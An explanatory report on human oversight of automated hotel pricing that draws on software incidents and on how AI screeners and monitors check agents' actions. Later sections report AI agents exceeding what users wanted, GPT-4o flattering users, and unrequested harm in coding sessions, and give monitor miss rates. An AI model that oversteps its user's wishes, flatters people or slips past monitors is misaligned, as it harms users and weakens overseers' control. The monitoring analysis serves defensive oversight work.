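The chain should interpret time per case with the same caution. A median of five seconds suggests that analysts aren't reading the cases, but an experienced analyst may need only 20 seconds for an easy one. The chain should compare times with catch rates. If analysts who take 30 seconds catch as many seeded errors as those who take two minutes, it can shorten its reviews. If they catch half as many, the difference shows how much the extra 90 seconds help.

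The records should also show what each approval covered. At Zalando, pricing managers approve the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall discount fits the country's limits. This is a sensible check on totals, but recording it as thousands of individual reviews would be misleading.

### Keep people able to price without the software

An analyst learns to price by committing to a number and later finding out how wrong it was. Someone who only approves the software's prices rarely gets this practice, and a new recruit may never get it. The analyst may still notice that €30 is wrong for a suite but lose the ability to tell whether €180 or €230 is right for a Saturday in October. The loss can stay hidden while the software works well, then show up during an outage or a sudden change in the market, when the hotel chain most depends on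 people.

The field experiments at Zalando and the car-parts retailer compared decisions over weeks or months, and didn't test whether years of working with software had weakened people's unaided judgement. A chain has to test this itself, and could do so by having each analyst price ten dates a week using only the bookings and market data. At four minutes a date, this would take 40 minutes of a 30-hour reviewing week. Blind reviews can count towards the ten.

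The analyst should also write down a demand forecast for each date so the system can compare it with the software's forecast and the actual bookings. Suppose an analyst's average error rises from 12% to 18% over a year. If the software's error on the same dates stays at 10%, the analyst is probably losing skill. If the software's error also rises, from 10% to 16%, demand has become harder to predict for both.

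Analysts should practice some jobs from start to finish. Once or twice a year, an analyst could price a whole weekend at one hotel without the software's forecast or recommendations, then compare the results with a colleague's. New analysts could do this every week for their first few months, before they start approving the software's prices.

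## Detect faults that affect many decisions at once

An analyst who judges one price at a time can miss an error that thousands of prices share. The example chain's prices all come from the same forecasting model, feeds of competitors' rates and business rules. A common fault is an error in any of these that affects many prices at once, often changing each by too little to trigger a flag.

Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that grow a single crop and are exposed to a single shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that, even without a shock, many employers or lenders using the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, although the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made different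 decision-makers' outcomes more alike, while sharing models had mixed effects. Two forecasts used by a hotel chain may therefore fail together if they were trained on the same data, even if different vendors built them.

### A 4% error across the chain

Suppose a faulty feed reports competitors' rates as too low, and the software cuts every price by an extra 4%. The chain flags changes above 10%. For simplicity, assume that every price changes daily and that the changes normally follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The fault raises the share of changes that exceed the limit from 4.6% to 11.8%, so 88% of the wrong prices go unflagged. An analyst who opens one of the flagged cases may see a fall of 11%, which looks like any other large change.

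The average change at a hotel should reveal more, because individual rises and falls partly cancel out. If a hotel's 2,190 prices moved independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.11%, and a 4% shift would be unmistakable. But prices at one hotel tend to move together. For n prices with a correlation of ρ between each pair,

standard deviation of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

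where s is the standard deviation of a single change. With a correlation of 0.2, this is 5% × √(0.2 + 0.8 / 2,190), or about 2.2%. The 4% shift is then only 1.8 standard deviations, and a hotel's average moves at least that far on about 7% of ordinary days. The 2,190 correlated prices reveal about as much as five independent ones would.

Averaging over all 500 hotels makes the shift much easier to detect. If the hotels vary independently, the chain's average has a standard deviation of 0.1%, so the shift is about 40 standard deviations.

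A chain-wide average can still hide a local fault. If the feed fails only for ten hotels in one city, the chain's average moves by 0.08%, which is less than one standard deviation. Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, explain that adding up the signals from all data streams works best when most streams shift, while watching the largest signal works best when few do. These results assume that the streams are independent, but streams from hotels in the same city are not. The chain should also calculate averages for each group that could share a fault, such as the hotels in one city or those that use one data supplier.

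Some faults grow slowly. If prices drift down by 0.2% a day, the chain's average change is only about two standard deviations below normal on a typical day. Yang and colleagues use a moving sum of the most recent observations. Over 20 days, the drift adds up to 4%, or nearly nine standard deviations if the days are independent. The chain should compare price levels as well as changes, because a sudden, lasting 4% error shows up in the daily changes only once.

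### When the whole market moves

Prices at different hotels don't vary independently, because a recession or an airline strike can lower demand at all of them. If the hotels' averages have a correlation of 0.2, the chain's average has a standard deviation of 1%, and the 4% shift is four standard deviations instead of 40. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.5. The average also can't show whether prices fell because of a fault or because of lower demand.

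A holdout group helps with both problems. Suppose the software prices 50 randomly chosen hotels without the competitor feed and the other 450 with it. A change in the market affects both groups, so it cancels out when the chain subtracts one average from the other. At a correlation of 0.2, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3%, and the fault shifts it by 13 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, the shift is 17 standard deviations, because more of the ordinary variation cancels out. The drawback is that 50 hotels have to do without competitor data.

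The chain can avoid that cost by running the previous version of the software in the background and comparing its prices with the current version's. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a similar method, "shadow deployments", which log a new version's output on live data without using it. The chain should compare average prices, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes.

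Like the flag that compares two models, these comparisons miss any fault that both sides share. Comparing versions is therefore a good test of new software, but it can test a data feed only if one version runs without that feed or uses another supplier's data.

### Which totals to watch

Besides the average change, the chain can watch the share of prices flagged in each region. In the example, that share rises from 4.6% to 11.8%, which is a clearer warning than any individual flag. A jump in the share of prices at their floor or ceiling is also suspicious, because the limits may be hiding wildly wrong calculations.

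Bookings provide a check outside the pricing software. Suppose each hotel normally gets 20 bookings a day and prices that are 4% too low bring in 6% more. That is about one extra booking per hotel, which nobody would notice. Across the chain, it is 600 extra bookings on a normal total of 10,000, well above the random variation of about 100 expected if guests book independently. This check is slow because it works only after guests have booked at the wrong price, but it helps distinguish a fault from a fall in demand.

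| Measure | Faulty feed cuts prices by 4% | Demand really falls |
|---|---|---|
| Average price change | Down | Down |
| Share of prices flagged | Up | Up |
| Share of prices at their floor | Up | Up |
| Bookings against the earlier forecast | Slightly above | Below |
| Gap from hotels priced without the feed | 4% | Near zero |

More measures also mean more false alarms. If the chain checks 20 measures in each of 20 regions every day, with limits three standard deviations from normal, it should expect about one false alarm a day. Such an alarm can reasonably prompt a person to look, but it shouldn't stop all pricing by itself.

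Similar monitoring suits AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends watching for changes in which software tools agents use and how often they use them. Each request to a customer database may look normal even when the number of requests has tripled.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a single fault affected many of its orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to new code for the system that sent Knight's orders to the market. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and on the server without the new code, the switch still activated that function.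 Knight had earlier moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order system and the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. In the next 45 minutes or so, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

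Knight capped how far each order's price could be from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to these 212 orders and couldn't stop a large number of orders at normal prices. A check on totals could have revealed the fault, because far more orders were leaving the system than customers' orders justified. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to an automatic stop.

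The SEC (2013) found that a simple second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the emails, could have prevented the failure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had also received a warning ten months earlier, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that weakness but still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. At the example chain, each feed should have a named person who responds to its error messages. The software should also stop using a feed that hasn't updated on time.

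### Freeze prices or restore the old ones

A freeze stops the software from publishing new prices. It works well if someone catches the fault early, but wrong prices that are already published stay in effect. To correct them, the hotel chain needs a saved copy of the last good prices. Those may also be out of date, because hotels have sold rooms since. The safest sequence is to restore the old prices, repair the fault and check a fresh set of prices before publishing it.

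Restoring the software can be harder. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* warns that an older model may also need the data definitions it was built to use, so the chain should save them together. At Knight, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes live, and controlling those actions more strictly. For a hotel, these include accepting bookings it has to honour.

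People also need to be able to reach the controls. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff (Cloudflare, 2026). A hotel chain should likewise ensure that someone on duty at night can stop the software even if the usual login fails.

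### Release changes to a few hotels first

A staged release, or canary release, applies a change to a small group first and stops if the results look bad. Suppose the example chain tries a new model at ten randomly chosen hotels. With a correlation of 0.2 between hotels, a 4% error would produce a gap of about six standard deviations between these hotels and the other 490 on the first day. A 1% error would produce a gap of only 1.6 standard deviations, so the chain would need more hotels or several days to detect it.

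Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes statistical tests that Netflix uses to check results continuously while keeping a strict limit on this risk. The tests can stop a release automatically. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that such tests finish sooner when they adjust for known differences between users; a hotel chain, for example, could adjust for city and season.

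The chain should also release changes to settings and data gradually. Cloudflare released software gradually but sent settings and data files to its whole network within seconds, which is how both outages spread. In November, a data file doubled in size and exceeded the limit of the software that read it. Engineers first suspected an attack, then restored an earlier file, according to Cloudflare. The company now releases most internal settings gradually, and its software keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one. That fallback wouldn't stop the faulty competitor feed, whose numbers are readable but wrong.

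A staged release also fails if the hotel chain measures the wrong result. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll it back fully, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The chain would make a similar mistake if it judged a new pricing model by bookings alone, because prices that are too low bring in more guests. It should compare revenue or profit as well.

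When changes overlap, it is harder to tell which one caused a fault. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code, on different dates and for different groups of users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that together they looked like broad, inconsistent deterioration, and that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The chain should therefore record which hotels received each change and when, and avoid starting two trials at the same hotels.

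### What a false stop costs

Stopping the software is expensive when nothing is wrong. Suppose the example chain takes €5 million in bookings a day. Prices that are 4% too low cost it up to €200,000 a day. Restoring yesterday's prices and freezing them costs, say, €25,000 on a quiet day, because some prices go out of date. If the restored prices avoid the whole loss, stopping pays when the chance of a fault is above 12.5%. Totals look strangest on days when demand is changing quickly, but if outdated prices would cost €150,000 on such a day, the chance has to be above 75%.

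The chain can reduce the cost by stopping only part of the system. If the feed fails in one city, the chain can freeze prices there, or block price cuts while allowing increases.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, tested cautious updating on 13 data streams, five of them partly artificial. Their system tried each retrained model on a small share of cases, and could return to the old model and pause further updates. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it the rollback, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the cautious system did better than three simpler policies on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. Every wrong prediction carried the same penalty, so the tests provide little evidence about the value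 of preventing a rare disaster like Knight's.

Sadeghian and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of pause. If the data were corrupted, the system waits until they recover or a time limit passes. After a poor update, it can resume early if the old model is doing badly enough. A hotel chain could use the same distinction, since repricing from a feed that is still broken would repeat the error.

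### The demand collapse of 2020

In early 2020, pricing models were wrong even though the incoming data were accurate. *Managing Hotel Revenue amid the COVID-19 Crisis*, a study based on interviews with 26 hotel revenue specialists between January and March, cites figures showing that by 21 March occupancy was down from 2019 by 96% in Italy, 67% in the United Kingdom and 59% in the United States. Rice (2021), in *Revenue Management in a Pandemic*, writes that the historical data behind many pricing systems became useless overnight.

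Almost everything became an exception. If a hotel averages 20 bookings a day with a standard deviation of four, a 60% fall puts bookings three standard deviations below normal. A flag for unusual bookings would then mark nearly every hotel each day, and the analysts would learn nothing new from it.

The specialists broadly agreed that the software would need 8 to 15 weeks to learn new patterns of demand, but in most places there was almost no demand to learn from. They made forecasts by hand instead. One described three scenarios, in which conditions stayed the same, improved or reached the worst case. Many relied on bookings from the past week or two, and those in Hong Kong, who made up half of the participants, also looked back to the SARS outbreak of 2003. The interviews ended in March, so the study can't show how accurate these forecasts were.

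Freezing prices or returning to the last good ones would not have solved the problem, because those prices were set for market conditions that no longer existed. Cutting prices wouldn't have filled the rooms either, since travel bans kept guests away at any price. Several participants warned that rates would be hard to raise again after a cut.

In a similar collapse, the example chain should stop sending individual flags and have its analysts set a new forecast for each hotel. At 15 minutes each, the 500 forecasts would take 7,500 of the team's 9,000 minutes a day. The software can keep forecasting in the background, and the chain can return each hotel to automatic pricing once the software's forecasts are again at least as accurate as the analysts'.

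## Use AI models to screen decisions before people do

A second automated system can examine every price the pricing software sets and pass only the doubtful ones to analysts. Most flags compare numbers, such as today's price and yesterday's. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also process text. A hotel chain can give the model the price, the forecast, local event listings and notes from hotel staff, and get back a verdict with a written reason.

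On the night of the concert, the 10% flag marked nothing because the price stayed at €180. A screener with the event listings could report that a band will play nearby, that the forecast hasn't changed and that €180 is probably too low. It could also clear the correct rise to €260, which the flag would have sent to an analyst.

A screener is less predictable than a flag. A flag with a 10% limit gives the same result every time, and anyone can work out why. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that language models can make up answers, misstate their confidence and respond differently when the wording of a request changes slightly. The screener should therefore quote the event listing or staff note behind its verdict, so that an analyst can check the verdict.

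### Build it in two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working screener. Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, can run commands on a developer's computer. In auto mode, a separate AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks Claude Code's riskier actions before they run. It compares each action with more than twenty written rules about what to block, a few exceptions, and the user's request.

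The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then reasons step by step only about the actions this check flags. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

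Nobody has shown that a screener for hotel prices would have the same rates, but suppose it did and 156 of the example chain's 156,000 daily changes were wrong. The quick check alone would send analysts about 13,400 changes a day, three times what they can review. The full process would send about 750, of which 130 would be wrong. Precision would be 17%, compared with 4.3% for the chain's numerical flag, and the analysts would have 12 minutes for each case.

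In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A price screener could make a similar mistake if it found a note about a concert and accepted a high price for the wrong weekend.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could sway its verdict. A hotel chain should likewise withhold the pricing software's reasons for a price from the model that screens its prices.

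Screening costs much less than human review. If screening costs one cent per price, the chain would pay €1,560 a day to screen every change, compared with €234,000 for two-minute reviews by analysts. Screening all 1,095,000 live prices, including those that haven't changed, would cost €10,950 a day. Screening each hotel's prices for a night together would cost €1,825.

### Compare its verdicts with people's

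To test the screener, analysts should judge a random sample of prices, including ones it passed, without seeing its decisions. Overall agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 0.1% of changes are wrong, a screener that passes everything will agree with perfect analysts 99.9% of the time. The chain should count separately how many right prices the screener marks and how many wrong prices it passes.

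A sample of 3,000 changes gives a reasonable estimate of the false alarms, but it contains only about three wrong prices, too few to estimate the misses. At 500 reviews a day, the chain needs 100 days to collect 50 wrong prices. It can get an earlier but rougher estimate from its file of past faults and from seeded errors.

When an analyst and the screener disagree, a second analyst should judge the price without knowing which verdict came from the screener, because the screener will sometimes be right.

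The chain has to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier replaces the model behind the screener, someone edits its instructions, or the pricing software changes and starts to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how an update changed what the classifier caught. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks. Anthropic improved it, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

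Suppose the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. The new one would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 that the old one caught, for a total of about 78 misses. The lower total doesn't show those 18 new misses. A hotel chain should check each of its own new misses, because one could be the €300 suite listed at €30. It should also keep some test cases away from the people who write the screener's instructions. Once they have adjusted the instructions to fit a case, that case no longer shows how the screener handles new ones.

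### When both checks miss the same errors

Suppose the chain's numerical flag and its screener each miss 10% of wrong prices. Out of 1,000 wrong prices, the flag misses 100. If the screener's misses are independent of the flag's, it misses ten of those 100, and only 1% of wrong prices get past both. If it misses 60 of them, 6% get past both. The screener's overall miss rate can still be 10%, because it may miss only 40 of the other 900. In general,

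share missed by both = m × q

where m is the share that one check misses and q is the share of those misses that the other check misses too. The screener's overall miss rate says little about q. The chain has to measure q on errors that the flag let through.

As with a second pricing model, giving the screener evidence that the pricing software lacks, such as event listings, should help to lower q.

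Anthropic has published rare figures on how people and a classifier checked the same commands. It paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them what the study measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The classifier checked the same dangerous commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
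|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

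The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The study compared the classifier with people clicking through routine requests, which is very different from an analyst spending two minutes on a price. But a tired analyst may behave more like the testers, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

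### Pricing agents in hotels

Hotels are starting to use AI agents to look for problems and opportunities. Lighthouse, a hotel software company, launched Revenue Agent in February 2026. According to Lodging Magazine, the company says the agent uses more than 3 billion data points a day to find unusual changes in the market and recommend what each hotel should do. It could therefore help with events that the pricing software has missed, but finding unusual market changes isn't the same as checking every price. Lighthouse says it aims to make hotels' commercial teams ten times as efficient, but that isn't a measured result.

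The company also says that Revenue Agent learns from what its users do. This could make its advice more relevant, but it could also lead the agent to overlook the same problems a manager does. If a manager always dismisses alerts about Sundays, the agent might stop sending them, even when a Sunday price is badly wrong. A hotel can guard against this by having the agent send a few randomly chosen alerts that it would normally leave out.

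For now, Revenue Agent recommends actions and people decide. Lighthouse is developing other agents that would carry out actions in pricing, marketing and distribution, within limits that each hotel sets.

### What replaces the approval request

Software developers have already gone through this change with coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, having earlier reported 93%. Most commands are harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may look more closely at a plan because it gives them a real choice, whereas a command is one of dozens or hundreds of small requests a day.

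Many users had already stopped approving each command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in. The figures don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments.

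The same study examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps to approve one at a time. An AI model made these classifications, and the researchers couldn't check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules.

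In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. If auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual approval sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they used each mode for.

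Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Monitor thousands of agents

Anthropic uses similar screening on its own research and engineering agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were running at once on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system reads records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

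Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand. Together, the figures imply 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people see roughly one in a million or two. The figures cover only what the monitors stopped, so they don't measure what the monitors missed. If people also read 50 random records a week and found no problem for a year, the true rate of problems could still be about 0.12%. At 50 million records a week, that would be nearly 58,000 records with a problem each week.

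A monitor that checks one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the work and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the agent continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which an agent had done something unwanted. The new safeguards caught considerably more of this behavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI didn't report what share they caught, and the agent didn't always repeat its earlier actions in the replays.

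Hotels will need to screen sequences of actions too if several agents can act on the same room. Suppose a pricing agent cuts a €180 room by 8%, a marketing agent adds a 10% discount, and a distribution agent sells the room through a website that takes a 15% commission. The hotel receives about €127, or 30% less, although each agent stayed within a 15% limit. A screener would have to check the combined effect of all three actions to notice the loss.

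Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. If a storm led agents to raise a dozen alerts at each of the example chain's 500 hotels within an hour, the analysts would need eight hours to review all 6,000. The agents could act thousands of times during those hours, so the chain needs an automatic limit on how much they can do before someone responds.

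Stopping everything is also harder when agents belong to different organisations. A chain can pause its own pricing agents, but not those of a travel website that keeps responding to the chain's last prices.

### A company that doubled its code

Software development also offers the best record of what happens to human review as AI output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

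Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

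The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Overloaded reviewers can skip some work or read less carefully, and this company's reviewers seem to have done both.

The code did not become obviously worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The review figures also come from a single company that gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so they can't show whether automated review kept quality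 up.

Wider data show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use, but that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. These developers already had less of their work reviewed before such agents were in use.

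### Who checks the screener?

One reason to screen decisions automatically is that no affordable team could read a billion agent decisions a month, or even the example chain's 156,000 daily price changes. People also lose concentration, as Anthropic's testers did, and their time is expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an employee of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer service agent. The letter argues that a bank should be able to say what risk each human check controls, and should gather evidence on whether the check catches serious problems or only adds delay.

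The main objection is that nobody checks most of the screener's verdicts, just as nobody checked most of the software's prices before, and the process may feel safer than it is. In the earlier example, the screener passes more than 155,000 changes a day, including about 26 that are wrong. Another AI model could check the screener, but then most of that model's verdicts would go unchecked.

Outside inspection is one response. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators may be more willing than employees to report a weakness, but they can't read a billion decisions either.

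The objection is strongest for rare and costly mistakes, which random samples seldom contain. Decisions that risk such mistakes should still have fixed limits or wait for a person's approval. The objection is weaker for common mistakes, because people can test one screener on a random sample far more easily than they can check every price.

A chain can answer much of the objection by using the time it saves to check the screener. Each day, the example chain's analysts could review the 750 screened cases and 3,000 random changes without doing more work than before. It would then take them 17 days, instead of 100, to collect 50 wrong prices. If the chain cuts the team to match the shorter queue, it loses its best way of finding out what the screener misses.
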